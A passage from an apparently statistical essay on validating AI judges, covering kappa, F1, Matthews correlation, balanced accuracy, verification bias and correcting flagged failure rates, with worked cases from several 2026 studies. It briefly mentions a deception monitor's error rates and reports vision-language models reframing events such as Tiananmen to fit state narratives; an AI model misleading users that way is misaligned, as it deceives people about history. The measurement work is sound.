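The experts marked most annotations as correct but disagreed about which ones were wrong. Ríos-García and colleagues compared each pair of experts on steps and on links. Kappa was negative in four of the six comparisons, and the published percentages show that in those four, the two experts never rejected the same annotation. One expert rejected 12.9% of the links, another 4.1% and the third 0.2%. The estimated error rate for links is therefore about sixty times as high with the strictest expert as with the most lenient, yet PABAK between those two is 0.737.

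Ríos-García and colleagues also point out that the experts agreed with the model more often (95.7%) than with one another (92.6%). This follows almost automatically from the way the experts disagreed. If two experts reject different annotations, each rejection is also a disagreement between them, so their disagreement with each other is the sum of their disagreements with the model. They would then agree more with the model than with each other even if its annotations were poor.

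The 68% also depends on links the model did not draw, because a record counts as ignoring evidence if it contains evidence that nothing later uses. The model was instructed to omit a link when uncertain. If the experts judged only the annotations it made, as the figures suggest, neither kappa nor PABAK would reveal missing links, and those missing links could make the 68% too high.

In one validation sample from *Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the judge flagged no responses. The paper presents a simulated witness that lawyers can practise questioning. In one test, a cooperative witness is asked whether they "dropped the ball", and fails by accepting the blame outright or turning hostile. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, passed 297 of 300 responses, so the reported failure rate is 1%.

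Humans labelled 48 of the responses and marked six as failures, while the judge passed all 48. Agreement was 87.5%, PABAK was 0.75 and AC1 was 0.858. Vetticaden and colleagues count a PABAK of at least 0.70 as strong agreement, which means at least 85% agreement. A judge that never flags anything meets that threshold whenever humans flag no more than 15% of the sample. If the humans were right about these six responses and the sample was typical, the true failure rate would be about 12%.

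Vetticaden and colleagues reread the six responses and concluded that the judge had applied the written rule correctly. They may well be right, and this is a much better defence of the 1% than PABAK. But if the six were not failures, the sample contained no failures, so it can't show whether the judge would have caught one.

### F1 and the Matthews correlation

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own answer to the kappa paradoxes, also published in 1990, was to report agreement separately for each label. Positive agreement is the share of all failure labels, from either rater, that the other rater matched. In the running example, the human gives 100 failure labels and the judge gives 377. Both flagged the same 80 outputs, which account for 160 of the 477 labels, so positive agreement is 0.34. Negative agreement, calculated the same way for the "not a failure" labels, is 0.98.

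Machine learning researchers call positive agreement F1, usually defined as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Positive agreement was a sensible proposal, because the low value immediately shows that the judge and human seldom flag the same outputs. But it falls as failures become rarer, as precision does.

Shankar and Bangdiwala describe positive and negative agreement as analogous to sensitivity and specificity. The analogy is loose, because each counts both misses and false alarms. The two judges described earlier, with 98% agreement and a kappa of 0.79, both have a positive agreement of 0.80 and a negative agreement of 0.99. But one raised 20 false alarms and the other missed 20 failures, so their flagged rates need very different corrections.

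F1 also depends on which label counts as positive. If a developer treats sound outputs as the positive class, F1 is the negative agreement, and the judge that never flags anything scores higher. Averaging the F1 scores of the two classes, weighted by class size, has nearly the same problem when failures are rare. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pick out relevant studies from their abstracts. Only 34 of 8,277 abstracts were relevant. The model's weighted F1 was 0.92, but its F1 for relevant abstracts was 0.05. A rule that rejected every abstract would have had a weighted F1 of 0.99.

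The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, here the human's labels and the judge's. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because, unlike F1 and accuracy, it is high only when a classifier does well in all four cells. From the counts, it is

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

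If a judge never flags anything, this becomes zero divided by zero, which researchers conventionally treat as zero. *Plus ça change*, a study of protein sequences, follows this convention.

The version in the first table comes from *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021), which shows that the Matthews correlation is J multiplied by a factor that depends on the failure rate and the flagged rate. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.95. When one case in 1,000 is positive, its J is 0.94 but its Matthews correlation is only 0.136. Both values are correct, because J reflects that the classifier is far better than guessing, while the Matthews correlation also reflects that only about 2% of its positive results are right.

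Despite the paper's title, Chicco and colleagues advise against using the Matthews correlation to compare classifiers tested on different datasets. In their example, one classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7 on a balanced dataset, and another has 0.8 for both on a dataset with 5% positives. The first has the higher Matthews correlation, 0.4 against 0.3, although the second is better at identifying both positives and negatives. They recommend Youden's J for such comparisons.

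Like agreement and kappa, the Matthews correlation, PABAK, AC1 and F1 stay the same if you swap the numbers of misses and false alarms. Balanced accuracy changes, and for the two judges with 98% agreement, it is 0.99 for the one that raises false alarms and 0.83 for the one that misses failures.

### The case for balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it equals (J + 1)/2 and ranks judges in the same order as J. J is named after William Youden, who introduced it in 1950, but Charles Peirce had published the same measure in 1884, the year of Finley's tornado forecasts. J is 0.52 for those forecasts and zero for a forecaster who always says "no tornado".

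Collot and colleagues make the fullest argument for choosing AI judges this way, in a paper that first appeared in 2025 and was later published at EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. Their premise is that most evaluations in industry are meant to compare models. Because the gap between two models' flagged rates is J times the true gap, they conclude that developers should choose the judge with the highest J. They suggest reporting balanced accuracy because its scale from 0 to 1 is more familiar.

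They want a statistic that doesn't change with the base rate, gives the same result whichever label is called positive, and weights accuracy on both classes equally. Precision and F1 fail the first two requirements, and plain accuracy fails the first. They reject kappa for the further reason that it measures consistency between two raters, not whether the judge is right.

Their first case is a pair of safety judges that agree with humans 85% and 90% of the time, both less often than a judge that never flags anything. The table adds kappa, the Matthews correlation and the flagged rates, calculated from their counts.

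| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives, false negatives | 63, 20 | 47, 36 |
| False positives, true negatives | 133, 784 | 69, 848 |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Agreement | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Flagged rate (true rate 8.3%) | 19.6% | 11.6% |

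Judge B scores higher than judge A on agreement, kappa and F1. Collot and colleagues prefer judge A, which has a J of 0.61 compared with 0.49 for B. If one model's true violation rate were ten points higher than another's, judge A would show a gap of about six points and judge B about five.

They also simulated 100,000 scenarios. In each, they drew three judges with random error rates and five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. They recorded which judge ranked the models most accurately, then checked whether each statistic, calculated on a separate labelled set, would have selected that judge.

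| Statistic used to choose the judge | Chose the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (average of the F1 scores for both labels) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Collot and colleagues report 200 outputs per model and 800 labelled examples in the main text, but 2,000 of each in the appendix for the same table, so the setup behind the exact percentages is uncertain. The order of the statistics is more reliable, since balanced accuracy had the smallest loss at every sample size they tried. They also understate its advantage in the main text, where they put the extra ranking error from using accuracy or F1 at 30–50%. By the table's figures, accuracy doubles the loss and F1 nearly triples it.

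### Where the better judge gives the worse rate

Choosing the judge with the highest J does not produce the most accurate flagged rate. In Collot and colleagues' example, a developer who followed their advice and published the raw rate would be off by 11.3 points, compared with 3.3 points if the developer had used the judge they reject.

This happens because balanced accuracy gives a point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity. That dataset had 11 times as many sound responses as violations, so a point of specificity affected 11 times as many labels. Judge A caught 16 more violations than judge B but also raised 64 more false alarms.

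Two judges with the same J can differ even more. The judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. A second judge with those two figures swapped has the same J (0.77) and the same balanced accuracy (0.885). On a model that fails 1% of the time, the first judge flags 3.8% of outputs and the second flags 20.8%.

Collot and colleagues could reply that they are interested in comparing models, and that both judges shrink the gap between two models equally. That is right on average. But a comparison also has to distinguish a real gap from chance variation, and false alarms add to that variation. With n outputs from each of two models that have similar failure rates, the standard error of the gap between their flagged rates is about √(2q(1 − q)/n). The expected gap is J times the true one. What matters for detecting a small gap is therefore J/√(q(1 − q)), and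 dividing this by the same quantity for a perfect judge, 1/√(π(1 − π)), gives

J·√(π(1 − π) / q(1 − q))

The number of outputs needed to detect a small gap is proportional to one over the square of the judge's Matthews correlation. The judge in the running example has a Matthews correlation of 0.40 at a 1% failure rate, so it needs about six times as many outputs as a perfect judge. The reversed judge has the same balanced accuracy but a Matthews correlation of 0.19, so it needs more than four times as many outputs as the first judge.

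By this measure, judges A and B in the first case are practically tied, at 0.43 and 0.42. In Collot and colleagues' second case, where the true rate is 20%, balanced accuracy even selects the weaker judge for this purpose. One judge has a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, and the other has 0.20 and 1.00. Balanced accuracy favours the first, 0.61 to 0.60, but the first has the lower Matthews correlation, 0.35 to 0.41, and would need roughly a third more outputs to detect the same small difference between models.

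The effect grows as failures become rarer. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a model's failure rate from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. With the example's judge, that takes about 10,500 outputs from each version. With a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, it takes about 21,700, even though that judge's balanced accuracy is higher (0.925 compared with 0.885). With perfect labels, about 2,300 would be enough. If J is known, dividing the measured gap by J corrects for the shrinking, but reducing the noise requires more outputs.

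The simulation would not have revealed this problem clearly. Most of its models had failure rates far above 1%, and the average was about 25%. Half of its judges were also worse than guessing, because the simulation drew each judge's sensitivity and false positive rate at random from between 0 and 1. Balanced accuracy is very good at rejecting such judges, but a developer choosing between two capable models as judges rarely needs help with that. In the appendix, Collot and colleagues tested labelled sets with as few as 0.5% violations, but this changed only the data used to choose the judge, not how often the models failed.

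The argument also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model. Collot and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations and mention judges that favour outputs from related models.

### Choosing a statistic for a purpose

Balanced accuracy lets a reader work out the size of the gap between two models' failure rates. If the flagged rates are 3.77% and 4.54% and balanced accuracy is 0.885, then J is 0.77. Dividing the flagged gap of 0.77 percentage points by J gives a true gap of one percentage point. But the reader can't tell whether the failure rate doubled from 1% to 2% or rose by a third from 3% to 4%.

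For a single model, balanced accuracy gives only the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction, and the numerator also requires the false positive rate. With a balanced accuracy of 0.885 and a flagged rate of 3.77%, the false positive rate could be anything from zero to 3.77%, so the failure rate could be from zero to 4.9%.

The Matthews correlation helps with planning how many outputs a comparison needs, provided that the validation sample is drawn at random from the outputs of interest. F1 is more useful when people will read what the judge flags, since it falls both when the judge misses failures and when it flags outputs that didn't fail, which wastes the readers' time. Even then, precision and recall are more informative separately than combined in F1. Yamoah and colleagues' screening model flagged about 14% of abstracts and caught 31 of the 34 relevant ones, so a reviewer could skip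 most of the reading and miss three relevant studies. The model's F1 was 0.05, which makes it look much less useful than it was.

Yamoah and colleagues' screening model had a kappa of 0.045 but an AC1 of 0.843, which they call strong. Rejecting every abstract would have raised AC1 to 0.996, so a high AC1 doesn't show that a model is useful. They also published the model's sensitivity, 91.2%, and specificity, 86.4%, which make its usefulness clear.

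Chicco and colleagues point out that a judge's results depend on three quantities (the base rate, sensitivity and specificity), so any single statistic loses information. A reader who knows the sensitivity and specificity can calculate every statistic in the first table for any failure rate, but can't work out both from any one of those statistics alone.

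## Measuring and reporting sensitivity and specificity

To correct a flagged rate, a developer needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and measuring them takes human labels. People can read only a small share of the outputs, so someone has to choose which ones to label. That choice can determine whether the estimate of sensitivity is sound or badly wrong, even with the same judge, annotators and number of labels.

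### Random samples

The simplest design is to draw outputs at random from the traffic of interest. The sample then represents that traffic, so any of the statistics can be estimated from its four cells.

However, a random sample contains few failures. At the running example's failure rate of 1%, a labeled sample of 500 contains about five. If the judge caught four of them, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 28% to 99%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no failures, in which case sensitivity can't be estimated.

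Specificity is measured much more precisely than sensitivity, but still not precisely enough for the correction. About 495 of the labels are for sound outputs, and if the judge passed 480 of those, the interval for specificity is roughly 95% to 98%. With a flagged rate of 3.77% and a sensitivity of 0.80, the corrected failure rate is below zero at the lower end of that interval and about 2.6% at the upper end.

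The same sample also offers a simpler estimate, which is the humans' own count. Five failures in 500 is 1%, with an interval of about 0.3% to 2.3%, and this already rules out the judge's 3.77%. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected rate is more precise than this count. They assumed that the judge has labelled an unlimited number of outputs and that its sensitivity and specificity both equal some value s. The correction is then more precise if

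π(1 − π) ≥ s(1 − s) / (2s − 1)²

The minimum s is about 85% when half the outputs are failures, which many judges can reach, but it rises to above 99% when only 1% are failures. The judge in the running example is well below that. Correcting its flagged rate with a random validation sample gives a standard error more than twice as large as the one from ignoring the judge and counting the failures that the humans found.

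A developer can still use the judge's verdicts to choose which outputs people read, because failures are about 100 times as common among the outputs it flags as among the rest.

### Samples drawn by the judge's verdict

Suppose the developer randomly samples 200 of the 377 flagged outputs and 200 of the 9,623 unflagged ones. On average, the humans would find the following.

| | 200 flagged outputs | 200 unflagged outputs |
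|---|---|---|
| Failures | 42.4 | 0.4 |
| Not failures | 157.6 | 199.6 |

The predictive values are correct because each is calculated from one column, and each column is a random sample of the outputs that received that verdict from the judge. PPV is 42.4/200, or 0.21, and NPV is 0.998. Statistics that combine the columns are wrong if the developer treats the 400 outputs as one random sample.

| Statistic | From the 400 labels as they stand | True value |
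|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Agreement | 60.5% | 96.8% |
| Failure rate | 10.7% | 1% |

This sample, like the balanced samples of hospital records, leaves out nearly all the misses, so sensitivity looks almost perfect. It also leaves out nearly all the sound outputs that the judge passed, which makes specificity look poor. If the developer put these values into the Rogan–Gladen correction, the estimated failure rate would be minus 73%.

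Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. A biopsy settles whether a man has the disease, but doctors recommend one only if his PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. They learn little about cancers in men below the threshold, so they can't tell how many the test misses. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 in which 26% had verification bias that their authors had not recognised, and a later review of 112 studies in major journals in which 54% had it.

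*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening* explains a simple correction that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983. It uses the proportions found among the checked cases to fill in the unchecked ones. The steps for the running example follow.

1. Of the flagged outputs that humans labelled, 21.2% were failures. Applied to all 377 flagged outputs, that gives 80 failures and 297 sound outputs.
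2. Of the unflagged outputs that humans labelled, 0.208% were failures. Applied to all 9,623, that gives 20 failures and 9,603 sound outputs.
3. Sensitivity is therefore 80/(80 + 20), or 0.80, and specificity is 9,603/(9,603 + 297), or 0.97.
4. The failure rate is (80 + 20)/10,000, or 1%.

Weighting the labelled outputs gives the same answer. Each labelled flagged output stands for 377/200, or about 1.9, outputs, and each labelled unflagged output stands for 9,623/200, or about 48. To compute these weights, a developer only needs to record how many outputs were flagged and unflagged, and how many of each the humans labelled.

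The repair requires that only the judge's verdict decides which outputs get checked. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that predictive values are unbiased if only the test result decides which patients get checked, but not if other information about the patient also affects the choice. A developer would break this condition by adding outputs that users had complained about, since complaints probably pick out worse outputs than the verdict alone would. Choosing outputs on which two judges disagree is less of a problem, because the developer can apply the same steps separately to each combination of verdicts.

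### Too few misses to count

The expected number of missed failures among the 200 unflagged outputs is 0.4, but the humans can only find a whole number of them, so no likely result gives an estimate close to the true sensitivity of 0.80. About two times in three they find none, and the estimated sensitivity is 1.00. A little over a quarter of the time they find one, which stands for 48 missed failures, and the estimate drops to about 0.62. If they find two, it drops to 0.45.

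The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* finds that the corrections fail when there are few false negatives. Reweighting removes the bias but adds no information about misses that nobody saw. If the humans find no failures in 200 unflagged outputs, up to about 1.5% of all unflagged outputs could still be failures. That would be around 144 misses, which would lower the sensitivity to 0.36 and raise the failure rate to 2.2%.

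Moving labels from flagged to unflagged outputs helps somewhat. In this example, the best division of 400 labels for estimating the failure rate is about 100 flagged and 300 unflagged. But the humans would have to read about 2,400 unflagged outputs to see around five misses.

Developers who check only the flagged outputs can't estimate sensitivity. They can estimate PPV, and multiplying it by the flagged rate gives a lower limit on the failure rate. Here the limit is 0.212 × 3.77%, or 0.8%, which leaves out every failure the judge missed.

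### Samples enriched with known failures

The other way to get more failures is to collect them from incident reports, earlier audits or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Suppose a developer runs the judge on 100 known failures and 300 sound outputs, and it flags 80 of the failures and nine of the sound outputs. Sensitivity is 0.80, with an interval of about 0.71 to 0.87, which is far narrower than labelling 500 randomly chosen outputs could give. Specificity is 0.97.

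This sample can't be used to estimate the PPV, because the PPV depends on how common failures are. In the sample, 80 of the 89 flags are correct, or 90%, against 21% on real traffic. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* gives the same warning about medical studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately. It adds that such studies tend to include people whose true condition is more clear-cut than in practice, a problem called spectrum bias.

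Collected failures give an accurate estimate of a judge's sensitivity only if the judge is as likely to flag them as it is to flag the failures that occur in use. Failures written by hand or taken from incident reports may be unusually blatant. Failures that the same judge found earlier are worse, because they will make its sensitivity look close to 1 whatever it really is.

The sound outputs must meet the same condition, and they matter more when failures are rare. In the running example, the flagged rate is 3.77% and the true failure rate is 1%. The table shows what happens if one of the judge's error rates differs between the validation sample and actual use.

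| Error in the validation sample | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| None (Se = 0.80, Sp = 0.97) | 1.0% |
| Failures too easy (Se = 0.95) | 0.8% |
| Sound outputs too easy (Sp = 0.99) | 3.5% |
| Sound outputs too hard (Sp = 0.95) | below zero |

An error of 15 points in sensitivity changes the estimated failure rate by about a sixth, while an error of two points in specificity multiplies it by 3.5. Sound outputs chosen to be difficult are useful for improving a judge, but they bias the estimate of specificity. Their use may explain the negative rates calculated earlier for OpenAI's deception monitor. Because 99 of every 100 random outputs are sound, a developer can easily draw sound outputs at random from real traffic, even if it collects failures wherever they turn up.

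### Dividing a labelling budget

If a developer can choose how many failures and how many sound outputs to include, equal numbers are seldom best. With m_F failures, m_S sound outputs and a flagged rate known almost exactly, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[π²·Se(1 − Se)/m_F + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m_S] / J²

At π = 1%, the formula multiplies the uncertainty about sensitivity by 0.0001 and the uncertainty about specificity by 0.98. Nearly all labels should therefore go to sound outputs.

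Lee and colleagues turn this into a rule. For a judge that looks for failures, it becomes

m_F / m_S ≈ q/(1 − q) × √((1 − Se)/(1 − Sp))

They suggest estimating the two error rates from a pilot of, say, ten outputs of each kind, then dividing the remaining labels in the proportion the rule gives. For the running example, the ratio of failures to sound outputs is 0.039 × 2.58, or about 0.10. Out of 400 labels, 37 would go to failures and 363 to sound outputs.

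Minimising the variance directly gives nine failures and 391 sound outputs. The rule assumes that the judge is nearly always right, and it replaces the failure rate with the flagged rate, which is almost four times too high here. The difference hardly matters for precision, as the standard errors below show, but the developer would learn very little about the judge's sensitivity from nine failures, so the rule's 37 is probably the better choice.

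Nobody knows whether an output is a failure until someone has labelled it, and finding 37 failures by random sampling would take about 3,700 labels. Lee and colleagues say only that sampling can sometimes influence the mix, so the rule is for developers who already have a stock of suitable failures.

The next table compares ways of allocating 400 labels in the running example. It assumes the judge has labelled enough outputs that its flagged rate has no sampling error.

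| How the developer spends 400 labels | How the failure rate is estimated | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Counting the failures | 0.50 points |
| Random sample | Rogan–Gladen | 1.13 points |
| 200 flagged, 200 unflagged | Reweighting | 0.33 points |
| 100 flagged, 300 unflagged | Reweighting | 0.30 points |
| 200 failures, 200 sound outputs | Rogan–Gladen | 1.55 points |
| 37 failures, 363 sound outputs | Rogan–Gladen | 1.15 points |

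The Rogan–Gladen estimate is nearly useless here because its standard error is more than one point and the true rate is only 1%. Reducing that error to 0.25 points would take around 7,700 sound outputs, or a judge with far fewer false alarms. Reweighting gives a much more precise estimate with the same 400 labels. When people can label outputs from the same traffic whose failure rate is being estimated, the best of these designs is to draw outputs by the judge's verdict and reweight.

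### When the base rate changes

The labels often come from different outputs than the ones whose failure rate is being estimated. For example, a developer may validate a judge once and then use it for months on new models that fail more or less often. The Rogan–Gladen method is designed for this situation.

Suppose a developer validates the running example's judge on one set of outputs, then uses it on new traffic with a different failure rate, 1%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both. If the validation sample is large enough that sampling error is negligible, four methods give these estimates of the new traffic's failure rate.

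| Method | 2% failures in validation | 50% failures in validation |
|---|---|---|
| Humans' failure rate in the validation sample | 2.0% | 50% |
| Prediction-powered inference (flagged rate minus the judge's excess over the humans) | 1.2% | 12.3% |
| Predictive values from validation | 1.7% | 20.1% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Only Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer. As Lee and colleagues show, the other three methods carry over a quantity that depends on how common failures are. The resulting error is sometimes small when the base rate changes only a little. In the second row, the error is (1 − J) times the difference between the two base rates, or 0.23 points in the first column. The same method is off by more than 11 points on a balanced sample.

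Lee and colleagues assume constant error rates because developers use the same judge and prompt on both datasets, but the rates can still change if the outputs become harder or easier to judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested the assumption on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, with two judges and answers from two models. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. The other judge had a J of 0.18 for Gemma's and 0.53 for Qwen's. On mathematics questions, the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance. In one comparison, correcting both models' results with shared error rates produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

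The paper recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. An interval that includes zero is necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates. Measuring J separately also uses some of the labels that sharing was supposed to save.

When failures are rare, the difference in J between two models can also be too small to reveal the problem. Suppose both models fail 1% of the time and the judge catches 80% of each model's failures, but it wrongly flags 3% of one model's sound outputs and 2% of the other's. The values of J are 0.77 and 0.78, too close to distinguish with an ordinary validation sample. If the developer corrects both flagged rates with the first model's error rates, the estimated failure rates are 1% and minus 0.3%. Detecting this requires comparing the false positive rates directly, on large samples.

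Lee and colleagues suggest a partial remedy as future work. If the judge's errors depend on something measurable, such as reply length, a developer could estimate error rates separately for short and long replies, correct the estimated failure rate for each group and combine the results.

### An audit whose judge missed more than half

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* for a reader to carry out the correction. They tested nine vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Seven came from Chinese developers. They mainly asked how often a reply advanced the Chinese government's official narrative, which they call state-aligned framing. For example, one model described a photograph of tanks near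 Tiananmen Square in June 1989 as a military parade.

Claude Opus 4.7 judged all 21,708 replies and found state-aligned framing in 10.9% of them. Three experts labelled 200 replies, and Yang and colleagues compared the judge's labels with the experts' majority label. They report 89.2% agreement, pooled over several measures. On state-aligned framing, the judge missed 23 cases and raised three false alarms. The numbers of true positives and true negatives can be calculated from these counts, the judge's recall of 0.44 and the sample size.

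| | Judge flags it | Judge does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State-aligned, according to the experts** | 18 | 23 | 41 |
| **Not state-aligned** | 3 | 156 | 159 |
| **Total** | 21 | 179 | 200 |

Agreement on this measure is 87%. Sensitivity is 18/41, or 0.439, and specificity is 156/159, or 0.981. The corrected rate is therefore (0.109 + 0.981 − 1)/(0.439 + 0.981 − 1), or 21.5%, about twice the published figure. This estimate is rough because the interval for sensitivity runs from about 0.28 to 0.60, which by itself means the corrected rate could be anywhere from 15% to about a third.

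The correction assumes that the sample needs no weighting. Yang and colleagues describe the sample as stratified, covering every model, language and type of prompt, but give no weights. They do not seem to have selected replies by the judge's verdict, since the judge flagged 10.5% of the sample and 10.9% of the whole set. If the sample is representative, the experts' rate of 20.5% (41 of 200) is a simpler and more precise estimate than the corrected rate.

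Yang and colleagues use their error rates differently. They start from the same equation for the flagged rate but treat specificity as approximately 1, because there were only three false alarms in 200. The flagged rate is then sensitivity times the true rate, and they conclude that the true rate is at least 10.91%. For the corpus as a whole, that is a safe conclusion. (The relevant denominator is the 159 replies without state-aligned framing, not all 200, which makes the false positive rate 1.9%. They give that figure elsewhere in the paper.)

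The lower limit doesn't hold for every reported group. With these error rates, misses outnumber false alarms only when the true rate is above about 3.3%. The judge flagged 1.6% of the replies that non-Chinese models gave to English prompts, and 2.2% of replies to distorted versions of the images. False alarms alone could account for either figure. The false positive rate must also vary between groups, because the judge flagged only two of 540 replies from non-Chinese models about less sensitive subjects.

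They also argue that comparisons between groups remain valid even though the judge misses some cases. If the judge has the same sensitivity in both groups and the behaviour is rare, sensitivity cancels out of the odds ratio. The table shows the main comparisons after the full correction, using the same error rates throughout.

| Group | Flagged rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese prompts | 16.0% | 33.5% |
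| English prompts | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| Chinese models | 12.9% | 26.2% |
| Non-Chinese models | 4.0% | 5.0% |

Correcting for the judge's errors raises the odds ratio between the two languages from 3.1 to 4.8. Sensitivity doesn't cancel out of the ratio, because the behaviour is common enough to appear in a third of replies, and false alarms make up a larger share of the flags on English prompts. If the error rates are the same in both languages, prompting in Chinese has a larger effect than Yang and colleagues report.

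The correction makes the comparison between Chinese and non-Chinese models less accurate. The judge missed 17 of 35 cases from Chinese models and all six from non-Chinese models, so a sensitivity of 0.44 is wrong for both groups. Based on the flagged rates, Chinese models produced state-aligned framing 3.2 times as often as the others. The ratio rises above five with the corrected rates, but it is 1.6 with the experts' labels. Yang and colleagues reported the uneven misses in an appendix and rightly treated 3.2 as an upper limit. But the uneven misses contradict their argument that sensitivity cancels. Six cases are too few to measure the judge's sensitivity on non-Chinese models, so a reliable comparison would require more labels for those models' outputs.

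The experts were also only partly blind to the judges. They answered every question themselves, but the labelling tool highlighted replies on which Opus and a second judge, GPT-5.5, had disagreed. This marked those replies as doubtful without revealing either judge's verdict.

### A review that could not find misses

In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) validated a judge in two ways, only one of which can show what the judge missed. Their system reads a hospital discharge summary, extracts each clinical event with its date, and writes a chronological account. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged both the dated events and the accounts.

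The judge found at least one error in 18 of the 52 accounts. Human annotators upheld at least one of its findings in 13 of those 18 and rejected all of them in the other five. Zhang and colleagues report 90.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.77, which they call substantial.

With 52 accounts, 90.4% agreement means five disagreements, and these are the five rejected accounts. The table behind the kappa therefore has 13 true positives, five false positives, 34 true negatives and no false negatives. The sensitivity of 13/13 follows from the procedure. The annotators reviewed all 52 accounts with a list of the judge's findings in front of them, and could strike out any finding they thought wrong. An account counted as containing an error if at least one of the judge's findings survived, so an error the judge had missed could not enter the comparison.

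The annotators could also edit the accounts, including the 34 without findings, and the system saved their edits. The number of those 34 that they corrected would have given some evidence about misses, but the paper doesn't report it. Even that would be weaker than evidence from a blind review, because an empty list of findings suggests that there is nothing to find.

This review does support an estimate of PPV, which is 13/18, or 72%, with an interval of about 47% to 90%. At least 13 of the 52 accounts, or 25%, contained an error. If every unflagged account also contained one, the share of accounts with errors would be 90% and the judge's sensitivity would be 0.28. Nobody would expect that many errors, but we can't narrow the range of 25% to 90% using the published figures.

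PPV also depends on what counts as one item. The judge listed 262 individual errors, and the annotators upheld 39, or 15%. One account contributed 100 of the 262, and the annotators upheld five of those. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge's error counts shouldn't be reported as validated error rates, and that the judge is better suited to ranking accounts by how many problems they have.

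Their validation of the dated events was much stronger because annotators checked all 15,891 events, whether or not the judge had flagged them. The annotators found 608 errors in dates or date labels, and the judge flagged 602. These totals and the published positive agreement of 0.631 imply that the two had about 382 errors in common. The judge therefore missed about 226 errors and raised about 220 false alarms, which gives a sensitivity of 0.63 and a specificity of 0.986.

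The totals match because the judge's mistakes cancel when 3.8% of the dates are wrong. If 1% of the dates in a later batch were wrong and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would flag about 2.1% of that batch.

The full review also found 175 errors in which the system had given a specific date to something that was already true before the patient arrived, such as a regular medication. The judge missed 169 of them. If the annotators had looked only at the judge's findings, as they did when scoring the judge on the accounts, those 169 errors would have counted as correct.

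### What a report should contain

In a few lines, a developer can report everything readers need to correct the estimated failure rate. The example below uses the same 10,000 outputs as before, with a sample drawn by verdict and weighted towards unflagged outputs.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw rate | The judge flagged 377 of 10,000 outputs (3.77%). |
| Sampling | We drew 100 of the 377 flagged outputs and 1,000 of the 9,623 unflagged outputs at random. |
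| Annotators | Two people who had no part in building the judge labelled all 1,100 without seeing its verdicts. |
| Four counts, as labelled | 21 true positives, 79 false positives, 2 false negatives, 998 true negatives |
| Weights | 3.77 for each flagged output, 9.62 for each unflagged output |
| Four counts, weighted | 79 true positives, 298 false positives, 19 false negatives, 9,604 true negatives |
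| Error rates | Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.97 |
| Corrected rate | 0.98% |

The unweighted counts are essential, even though the corrected rate is calculated from the weighted ones, because they show that the estimate of 19 misses is based on only two outputs. The interval for two in 1,000 runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%, so the true number of misses could be between two and about 69. With about 69 misses, sensitivity would be as low as 0.53 and the failure rate as high as 1.5%. A full interval would also include the uncertainty in the flagged outputs. Lee and colleagues give a formula for such an interval for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

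Readers need to know who the annotators were because their labels define what counts as a failure. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the two clinicians who evaluated the finished accounts also wrote the rules for what an account should include. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate disagreement. If annotators saw the judge's verdicts, the report should say so and explain whether they could add failures the judge had missed. Labels can be wrong even when annotators don't see the verdicts, so they need separate checks.

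If the sample covers several models or kinds of output, the report should give the four counts separately for each. Yang and colleagues' figures for Chinese and non-Chinese models show how large a difference a combined table can hide.

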